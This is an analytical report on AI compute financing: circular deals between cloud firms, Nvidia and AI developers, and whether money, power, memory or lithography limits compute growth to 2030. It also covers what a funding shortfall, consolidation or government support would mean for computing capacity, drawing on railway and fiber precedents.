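OpenAI's figures fit the critics' account better. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025, around $16 billion or $17 billion, went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.1 billion, so investors must have funded part of what it paid Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's sales still covered less than half of its costs.

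### Orders from developers that cloud companies fund

The same question applies to cloud companies' order backlogs, the services they have sold under contract but not yet delivered. Microsoft said in January 2026 that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog came from OpenAI. A month later, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI's contract with AWS grew from $38 billion to $138 billion.

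| Cloud company | Developer | Reported contract | Does the cloud company fund the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $138 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $100 billion | Yes |
| Oracle | OpenAI | $300 billion | No |

Microsoft, Oracle and AWS together had about $1.9 trillion of undelivered orders in mid-2026. On these figures, the cloud companies fund developers that account for $488 billion of this, or about a quarter. If Oracle's contract is included, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 40%.

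Both shares are approximate. The contract totals include some computing that the cloud companies have already delivered, and the backlog may not include all of the newest contracts. The table omits smaller deals with the same developers, and it omits Google because Google reports Anthropic's orders only as part of a much larger backlog.

The cloud companies' own investments would cover only a small part of these orders. Amazon's $50 billion would pay for 36% of OpenAI's contract with AWS, and its investment in Anthropic would pay for a much smaller share of Anthropic's. This weakens the claim that suppliers are simply buying their own products. The reliability of the backlog therefore depends on the developers' future sales and their ability to raise money from others.

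### How a failure would spread

A supplier that funds a customer loses both its orders and its investment if the customer fails, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk".

Nvidia has the most connections. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counts at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023. If OpenAI stopped paying after all of the Ohio leases had begun, Nvidia could lose its $30 billion investment and owe up to $105 billion under the guarantee. The maximum total of $135 billion is about twice Nvidia's $65.3 billion profit in its latest quarter, which ended in October.

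Nvidia could survive that, but its profit would be falling at the same time, because OpenAI's landlords would order fewer chips and other customers might have trouble borrowing. Nvidia has also promised to spend $390 billion on supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. That equals more than three years of its production costs at the latest rate.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell who was exposed. The Federal Reserve estimated in November that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this lack of clarity could worsen a market selloff.

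Guarantees for other companies are a small part of the $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments the Fed counted. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from company filings and put the guarantees at $115 billion, or about 4%. Adding Nvidia's August guarantee raises the share to about 7%. The rest is leases and purchase orders, which can still spread losses because developers and suppliers borrow against them.

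### Telecom equipment loans around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Motorola also lent money to new phone and internet carriers, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By 2000, Lucent had committed roughly $8 billion to such financing, equal to about a quarter of its yearly sales.

One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, a young carrier to which it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A US court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment well before the carrier needed it, which raised Lucent's reported revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return a loan repayment of about $244 million, including interest.

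Relative to sales, Nvidia is more exposed than Lucent was. Its $99 billion of stakes and $105 billion guarantee equal 44% of its annualized sales. But they equal only about nine months of its profit, while Lucent's commitments were several times its profit for 2000. Much of Nvidia's support is also in shares, which a customer can't default on. Nvidia's position becomes more like Lucent's as it moves from buying shares to guaranteeing rent.

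The customers are different too. Many of the new carriers had few subscribers, and much of the fiber they laid stayed unused for years, whereas AI developers were short of chips in 2026 and their revenue was growing severalfold a year. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow also limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026, though that difference is now shrinking.

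In one respect, AI suppliers are in a worse position than telecom suppliers were. Fiber from 2000 could still carry traffic a decade later, so whoever bought it cheaply could wait for demand to grow. Chips that stand idle for five years will be worth very little, even if demand has grown by then.

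## Whether money runs out before chips and power

In 2026, a shortage of memory chips limited AI computing more than a shortage of money did, at least for companies with strong credit. But chip production can keep growing until 2030, and buying and installing all the chips that factories could make by then would cost roughly $8 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Money will probably become the tighter limit unless AI revenue keeps growing by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.5 a year.

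### The largest training run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. It considered electricity, chips, training data and latency. Latency matters because many steps of a training run have to happen in order, so beyond some point extra chips no longer make the run faster.

The study left out how large a training run one developer could fund from its own sales, so the last two rows of the table add that limit.

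| Limit | Assumed supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |
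| Money, with revenue of $150 billion | $75 billion for computing | 3 × 10^28 to 10^29 |
| Money, with revenue of $441 billion | $220 billion for computing | 9 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times as many operations as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

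The money rows assume that the developer spends half of its revenue on computing, and a tenth to a third of that on one training run. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic and that computing per dollar improves 30% a year, starting from an H100 at today's rent of about $2 an hour. The $441 billion revenue figure is what Anthropic's share price implied for late 2030 under the earlier assumptions, and $150 billion is the low end of PitchBook's bear scenario.

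For a developer with $441 billion of revenue, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $49 billion, or 22% of its computing budget. The developer could afford this, but would have less left for experiments than developers have usually wanted. Money and the power available at one site therefore limit a single run to about the same size.

### Power

The 2024 study projected that US data centers would have about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. Construction has gone much faster. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said the United States was on course to add about 20 gigawatts that year.

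A later forecast also looks low. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI put US power demand from AI at 5 gigawatts and said it could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030, as Huq (2025) reported. If the US added 20 gigawatts a year, it would pass 50 in early 2028. The same forecast had the power needed for a single training run growing from 100–150 megawatts to more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Latitude Media.

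Analysts disagree about whether power supply can keep up. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the most acute limit on US computing. Patel thinks developers can get around it by generating power on site, with gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels and batteries. These cost more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. He estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

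Time is a more serious problem than price. Grid connections and permits can take years, and late power has already delayed projects such as Oracle's in New Mexico. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could free 92 to 297 gigawatts of US capacity by 2030. The largest part, 65 to 130 gigawatts, would come from faster and better use of grid connections. McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects that the power sector could add more than 150 gigawatts for data centers by 2030 even if demand is low.

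Those amounts would be enough for the spending that forecasters expect. The nearly $2 trillion of capex that Gartner forecasts for 2030 would buy 38 to 50 gigawatts of computing worldwide. If 70% of it went to the United States, as it does now, and cooling and other losses added a quarter to the power needed, the country would need 33 to 44 gigawatts of new power that year. Even the low end of RAND's range would cover two to three years at that pace.

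### Memory, packaging and lithography

An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply the data, and packaging to join the two. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became scarcer, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was able to expand packaging quickly. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory production takes longer to expand. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, which take about two years to complete. Patel expects no large new factories before late 2027 or 2028.

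Advanced logic had more slack. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, so they could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. Patel thinks that option is nearly exhausted, since Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer, but the 12% share suggests some room remains. Scientific American reported that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

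By 2028 or 2029, Patel expects the limit to be lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. His estimate works as follows:

1. The chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems require about 2 million passes through a machine.
2. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
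3. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, rising to about 100 in 2030, which brings the total to around 700.
4. If all 700 made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit at the machines' current performance, because some of the same machines are needed for phones and computers. Future improvements in the machines would raise the limit. The spending Gartner forecasts for 2030 would buy at most a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

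### How many gigawatts revenue can rent

A developer with $100 billion of revenue that spends half of it on computing can rent about 5 gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt a year. At the $9 billion to $13 billion that developers seem to pay, it could rent 3.8 to 5.6 gigawatts. The next table applies that range of rents to revenue in the autumn of 2026.

| Developer | Annualized revenue | Capacity that half of revenue rents | Capacity expected at the end of 2026 |
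|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $80 billion | 3.1 to 4.4 gigawatts | About 5 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 1.9 to 2.8 gigawatts | 5 to 6 gigawatts |

Anthropic's sales can pay for most of its capacity, while OpenAI's can pay for about half at best. For 2027, Anthropic plans 9.5 gigawatts and OpenAI perhaps 12. Renting that much capacity would cost $194 billion to $280 billion a year. If half of revenue goes to computing, the two companies would need revenue of $390 billion to $560 billion. If their combined revenue doubled to $260 billion by October 2027, it would pay for about half to two thirds of those plans, and investors would have to fund the rest.

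OpenAI's longer-term ambitions would cost far more than its current revenue. Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Building that much would cost about $2 trillion a year. Renting it would require OpenAI's revenue to rise by about $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion every year.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Developers can temporarily expand their computing faster than the world's supply grows by renting chips that other companies would have used. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

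Newer figures reduce this headroom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, the two developers would reach 80% of it in about three years, around the end of 2028. They also have to compete with Google, whose AI lab had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. If the top five developers started with 45% of the stock and all grew fourfold a year, they would use all of it within two years.

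The capacity to serve customers is growing much faster than computing power measured in operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Developers can therefore serve more customers with a given increase in computing power, which helps revenue more than it helps training.

Once the headroom is gone, frontier training compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's computing does too. Epoch AI calculates that capex would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling is enough only if a dollar buys twice as much computing each year. If it buys only 30% more, capex has to grow 3.1-fold a year. The table also shows capex growing 70% a year, the hyperscalers' recent pace. The table assumes world output of $120 trillion in 2027, growing 5% a year in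 current dollars.

| Year | Capex grows 1.7x a year | Capex doubles | Capex grows 3.1x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion (0.8% of output) | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion (1.3%) | $2 trillion (1.6%) | $3.1 trillion (2.5%) |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion (2.2%) | $4 trillion (3.0%) | $9.6 trillion (7.3%) |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion (3.5%) | $8 trillion (5.8%) | $30 trillion (21%) |
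| 2031 | $8.4 trillion (5.7%) | $16 trillion (11%) | $92 trillion (63%) |

The starting point is probably too low, because analysts expect the five hyperscalers alone to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If it were 40% higher, the doubling path would reach each level of spending about six months earlier.

On the fastest path, lithography machines would limit growth before money ran out. The $9.6 trillion spent in 2029 would buy about 250 gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt, but the machines could supply chips for only 200 gigawatts even in 2030. The doubling path would reach that ceiling in 2030, when spending would also equal almost 6% of world output. Epoch AI considers growth on this scale feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

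### Longer waits for larger projects

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would slow because larger projects take longer to deliver. If investors fund growth one step at a time, fewer steps fit into a decade when each takes longer.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
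| A data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI adjusts for lead times and puts the date at about 2035. The delay accumulates as the computing grows. If growing 2.2-fold takes one year at $15 billion, two years at $150 billion and nearly three at $1 trillion, the whole increase takes about ten years instead of five.

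Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Better tests of AI systems might let investors predict revenue before a model is on sale. Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI thought the added delay might be only half as long as it had estimated, but still expected a slowdown.

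Developers don't have to wait for one project to finish before ordering the next. A factory that takes four years to build delays the first chips, but if companies start a larger factory every year, output grows every year after that. Anthropic has signed for capacity that starts as late as 2031 without waiting to see what its 2027 capacity earns. Lead times slow growth only to the extent that investors insist on seeing results from one project before funding the next.

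Spending since then has not slowed. In mid-2025, OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute. Growth of 2.2-fold would have taken that to $29 billion by mid-2026, or about $26 billion after the lead-time adjustment. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year.

Data on the largest individual data centers support the argument more. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents was due in July 2026, but the largest planned for the start of 2028 has 3.7 million, which implies doubling only every ten months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown in total computing, because companies may still announce larger sites and a developer can spread its computing over several.

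### How shortages raise the cost

A chip shortage also makes money run out sooner, because each gigawatt costs more. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of large technology companies' capex in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the price of memory jumped early that year. If memory prices doubled again, a gigawatt would cost about $49 billion instead of $38 billion, and $1 trillion would buy 20 gigawatts instead of 26.

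Higher rents have the same effect on developers. If rents rose 30% on all contracts, $100 billion of revenue would support 3.8 gigawatts instead of 5. But the increase falls mainly on companies that buy late. Patel had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost their owners about $1.40. A developer with an older five-year contract keeps paying the old price.

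Money can relieve a shortage, but only after a delay. Customers have offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines, according to Epoch AI. A lack of money can also cause a shortage later. Memory makers' losses in 2023 discouraged them from building the factories that AI companies needed three years later. A funding slump in 2027 could cause a chip shortage around 2030 if suppliers canceled expansion and demand then recovered.

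### When each limit comes first

Chip rental prices help show whether chips or money are the limit. Rents rise and buyers queue when chips are scarce, while a shortage of money leaves chips unused and lowers rents. In 2026, rents rose, memory makers sold nearly everything they could produce, and Axios concluded that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also found that demand was growing much faster than capacity. Chips were therefore the limit for Anthropic and the hyperscalers, but money was already the limit for financially weaker companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave.

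Memory will probably remain the main limit for strong buyers through 2027. After that, whether money runs out first depends mostly on revenue. The next table starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $130 billion as of October 2026 and assumes that they spend half of their revenue on computing, at $11 billion per gigawatt.

| Yearly revenue growth | Combined revenue in October 2030 | Capacity that half of revenue rents |
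|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $0.7 trillion | 30 gigawatts |
| 2x | $2.1 trillion | 95 gigawatts |
| 2.5x | $5.1 trillion | 230 gigawatts |
| 3.1x | $12 trillion | 550 gigawatts |

Chip factories could probably supply the two companies with 150 to 240 gigawatts by the end of 2030. This assumes that the world had about 25 gigawatts of AI computing at the end of 2025 and added another 25 in 2026. It also assumes that yearly additions then rise steadily to between 100 and 200 gigawatts in 2030, and that the two companies get half of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power use in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, which is consistent with the starting point.

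- **Money comes first** if revenue grows more slowly than about 2.3x to 2.5x a year. The two companies' growth from August to October 2026 was at the bottom of that range.
- **Chips come first** if revenue grows faster than that, or if investors keep covering much of the bill. If investors paid for half of all computing through 2030, chips would become the limit at revenue growth of about 1.9x to 2.1x.
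- **Power comes first** if US construction stays at 20 gigawatts a year and other countries don't make up the difference. The two companies' half of the world total would then be only about 84 gigawatts in 2030, and revenue growth above 1.9x a year would be enough to pay for all of it.

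## What happens to compute when funding falls short

If AI companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, the world's AI computing power would keep growing for years, but more slowly. Each year's spending would still add new chips to the ones they already have. Chips ordered before funding fell short would also keep arriving for a year or more.

### From missed revenue to missing capacity

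A shortfall usually takes one to three years to affect the amount of computing in use:

1. A developer's revenue falls below its forecast. It still has to pay for the computing it ordered, so it signs fewer new contracts.
2. Within months, lenders raise interest rates or stop lending to weaker companies.
3. Builders without a firm tenant or loan delay or cancel projects. Those well into construction usually continue, because a half-finished building earns nothing.
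4. Cloud companies order fewer chips, and chip suppliers postpone new production lines.
5. The canceled data centers would have opened one to three years later, so that is when growth in computing slows.

The delay can be longer for the largest sites. Epoch AI expects a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, to take about two years and Meta's Hyperion to take four to five.

Some of the money a developer counts on could be delayed if the developer misses its targets. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so late data centers could delay that money too.

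The sequence can also start with the lenders, as it did for CoreWeave in the autumn of 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic warns in its amended filing that some suppliers need outside financing, and that without it capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Anthropic has to pay its three main cloud suppliers a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. These minimums total $276.2 billion, or 31% of its commitments as of November 2, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

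| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for any capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
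| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, starting in January and March 2027 |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of a larger commitment | This part ends if Lambda can't secure a lease for the facility |

Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments as conditional or possible to terminate. But those commitments account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months, so they offer little relief at the start of a slump.

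Ending the SpaceX rental would help more, because it would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would drop this contract first. SpaceX would then bear the loss. In the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

Anthropic also has enough cash to keep paying for some time. If its revenue leveled off at $68 billion a year, its other costs stayed at $31 billion and it kept every contract in its November 10 filing, it would be short by about $34 billion in the first year and $80 billion a year after that. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering, which raised about $79 billion more. Together these would cover the shortfall until about the end of 2029.

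A long period without growth would also be worse than the case Anthropic says it plans for. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei described planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning revenue should fall below it only about one time in ten. The first cuts would therefore probably come from builders with less cash and no such margin for error.

### Why computing grows after spending stops

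Companies' annual purchases of computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If companies bought 1 unit last year, they bought 0.4 units the year before, 0.16 the year before that, and so on. The total stock is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 units.

If spending then stays flat and chips improve 1.3-fold a year, companies buy 1.3 units next year. The stock rises to 2.97 units, or about 1.8 times its previous size. The table continues this calculation and repeats it for two cuts in spending.

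| Yearly spending | Stock growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising on trend | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 15.6x |
| Stays flat | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.5x | 4.1x |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Falls by three quarters, then stays flat | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.8x |

The table leaves out chip retirements, which hardly matter at first because most of the stock is new. But if chips last five years, owners will retire everything they bought in the last boom year at about the same time. After a three-quarters cut in spending, those retirements would slightly exceed new purchases in the fifth year, and the stock would shrink.

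### Keeping the largest run growing

A developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while by taking computing from customers or experiments. Suppose it uses 40% of its computing to serve customers, 50% for experiments and 10% for its largest run. It wants to keep growing that run fourfold a year, but its total computing grows only as fast as the world's stock of computing does when spending is flat.

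| Units of computing | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 178 | 279 | 411 |
| Largest run | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Left for customers and experiments | 90 | 138 | 119 | None |

The developer can stay on trend for two years, but in the third year the training run would need more computing than the developer has. If the developer kept experiments at 50 units in the second year, it would have 69 units left for customers. Customers would have had 112 units at their original 40% share, so the developer would give up 38% of its possible sales.

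The revenue a training run displaces depends on the gross margin. At a margin of g, each dollar spent on inference supports 1 / (1 − g) dollars of revenue. A run of 10^28 operations costs about $9 billion, so it would displace $18 billion of revenue at a 50% margin, $30 billion at 70%, and $60 billion at the 85% implied by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026.

These losses occur only if customers are waiting for the capacity. If funding is short because demand is weak, some chips are already idle, and the developer can use them for training and lose almost no revenue. If lenders withdraw while demand is strong, the developer has to turn away paying customers to do a larger training run. It can avoid that loss by taking the compute from experiments instead, but then it learns less about how to train its next model.

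### A gradual slowdown

In 2025, Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argued that growth in training compute would fall sharply once developers could no longer increase their spending. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and their cost about 2.35-fold. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 system probably couldn't get funding unless AI had become far more capable by then.

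Once spending stops rising, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve, which Nesov estimates at 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost seven years instead of less than two. Training systems could grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter expects growth of about 1.56-fold a year instead, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would fall. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about five years. Nesov replies that lower margins can reduce costs only once, which would save less than three of the 22 years.

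Based on current plans, the slowdown could begin earlier than Nesov expected, at least at individual sites. The 2028 system Nesov describes would match about 15 million H100s, while the largest data center planned for the start of that year would match 3.7 million. A developer could still combine several sites.

Slower growth in computing could delay new AI abilities by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that, on OpenAI's projected compute spending, AI able to complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The estimate assumes that AI doesn't greatly speed up its own development.

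### A sharp contraction

Spending could fall instead of leveling off, because many companies have borrowed on the assumption that it will keep rising. If chips provide 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, buying 2.5 times as much computing requires about 1.9 times as much spending. If spending stayed flat for a year, a chip supplier that had planned for that growth would have sales 48% below plan. It would have less money to support its customers, and lenders would have less reason to rely on its guarantees.

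Neoclouds could also have trouble refinancing their loans. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that chips lose value faster than their owners repay the loans against them. Short-term rents for H100s fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. An owner repaying a five-year loan in equal installments would still have owed 60% of it after two years, while its chips earned only about 43% of their original rent.

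However, rents rose again in early 2026, and such swings affect owners with long contracts less. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors were concerned in October 2026 about how many of these indebted companies the market and Nvidia could support.

Other writers expect a wider crash. Sherer warns in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble. Such a crash would probably require revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic to stall for much longer than it had by December 2026, because their contracts support so much of the industry's debt.

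### Consolidation

When an owner of AI chips goes bankrupt, the chips usually stay in use under a new owner. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an expert who expects a failing neocloud's assets to be sold at a new price. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $0.9 billion a year to run and rents for $9 billion or more, so rent would have to fall by about 90% before shutting it down saved money.

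Elon Musk predicts "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. He argues that companies need revenue from outside AI data centers to survive (Woollacott, 2026, *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*). Musk has an interest in this outcome because SpaceX has such revenue and could buy from weaker rivals. Feeley also expects companies with strong credit to buy distressed sites cheaply, mainly for their power connections.

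Computing could become much cheaper if data centers were sold at low prices. At 7% interest, the owner of a new one-gigawatt data center needs about $8.3 billion a year in rent. A buyer that paid half the construction cost would need only $4.6 billion. But the buyer might keep the difference instead of lowering the rent, especially if only a few large companies were left to rent from.

Consolidation preserves existing computing capacity but discourages new construction, because few companies will build a data center for $38 billion if they can buy a similar one for $19 billion. It also does little to help projects that have not secured power or chips. A well-funded developer could therefore grow faster than before for a year or two, while the world's total computing capacity grew more slowly.

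### What happened to railways and fiber

British railway building in the 1840s shows that construction can continue long after investors lose confidence. Parliament authorized about 3,000 miles of track in 1845, and investment peaked a few years later at 7% of GDP, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Railway share prices fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Yet companies opened the most track in 1848, about 1,180 miles. Openings then fell 77%, to about 270 miles in 1851.

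Despite the crash, the network was three times as long in 1851 as in 1844. Trains used the new lines as soon as they opened, but yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,100 in 1849. Total revenue rose because there was so much more track, but investors earned far less on each mile than they had expected.

The railways also consolidated. *railways construction* (2008) reports that 15 companies held 61% of the industry's capital after the boom and 80% by 1870. Investment recovered and peaked again in 1865–66. The mathematician and historian Odlyzko estimates that the booms of the 1840s and 1860s each used capital worth 15% to 20% of a year's GDP.

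After the fiber boom of the late 1990s, US telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003, and by common estimates at least 85% of the fiber was still unused around 2005. Global Crossing, which had built an international fiber network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

Chips lose most of their value if they stand idle for a few years, unlike track and fiber. The railway and fiber precedents therefore apply much better to buildings and power equipment than to chips. Buildings and power equipment make up about 40% of McKinsey's estimate of AI data center spending.

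### Government support

A government could prevent some cancellations by guaranteeing loans, cutting taxes or buying shares in AI companies. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI computing. She soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

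But later that month, Sacks said the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI investment. The People United's campaign letter, *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, cites that remark as a sign that a rescue is possible. The letter also reports that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company.

President Trump has shown interest in such stakes. In June 2026 he discussed companies giving shares to the public, while officials held early talks about buying some (ChinaTechNews, *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake in AI*, 2026). When asked in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A developer could spend the money from selling new shares on chips, but would raise nothing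 by giving shares away.

Loan guarantees would help financially weaker builders most. If a guarantee lowered a builder's interest rate from 15% to 7%, the rent needed for a one-gigawatt data center would fall by about 21%. OpenAI has also asked the government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. If the credit applied to the whole cost of a data center, the same private money would buy about 1.5 times as much capacity. That increase equals only about four months of growth at the recent pace of fourfold a year, and neither policy would bring in customers.

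An open bailout would face opposition from both left and right. The conservative columnist Horowitz compares it to the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 (*The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, 2026). The progressive Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also refused to shield AI companies from legal liability for harm, although that is a separate issue from their debt (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

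Indirect help is therefore more likely than an open rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bill before Congress would provide such help. Faster permits would reduce the interest that builders pay before they start collecting rent, but they would do little for a builder that can't get a loan.
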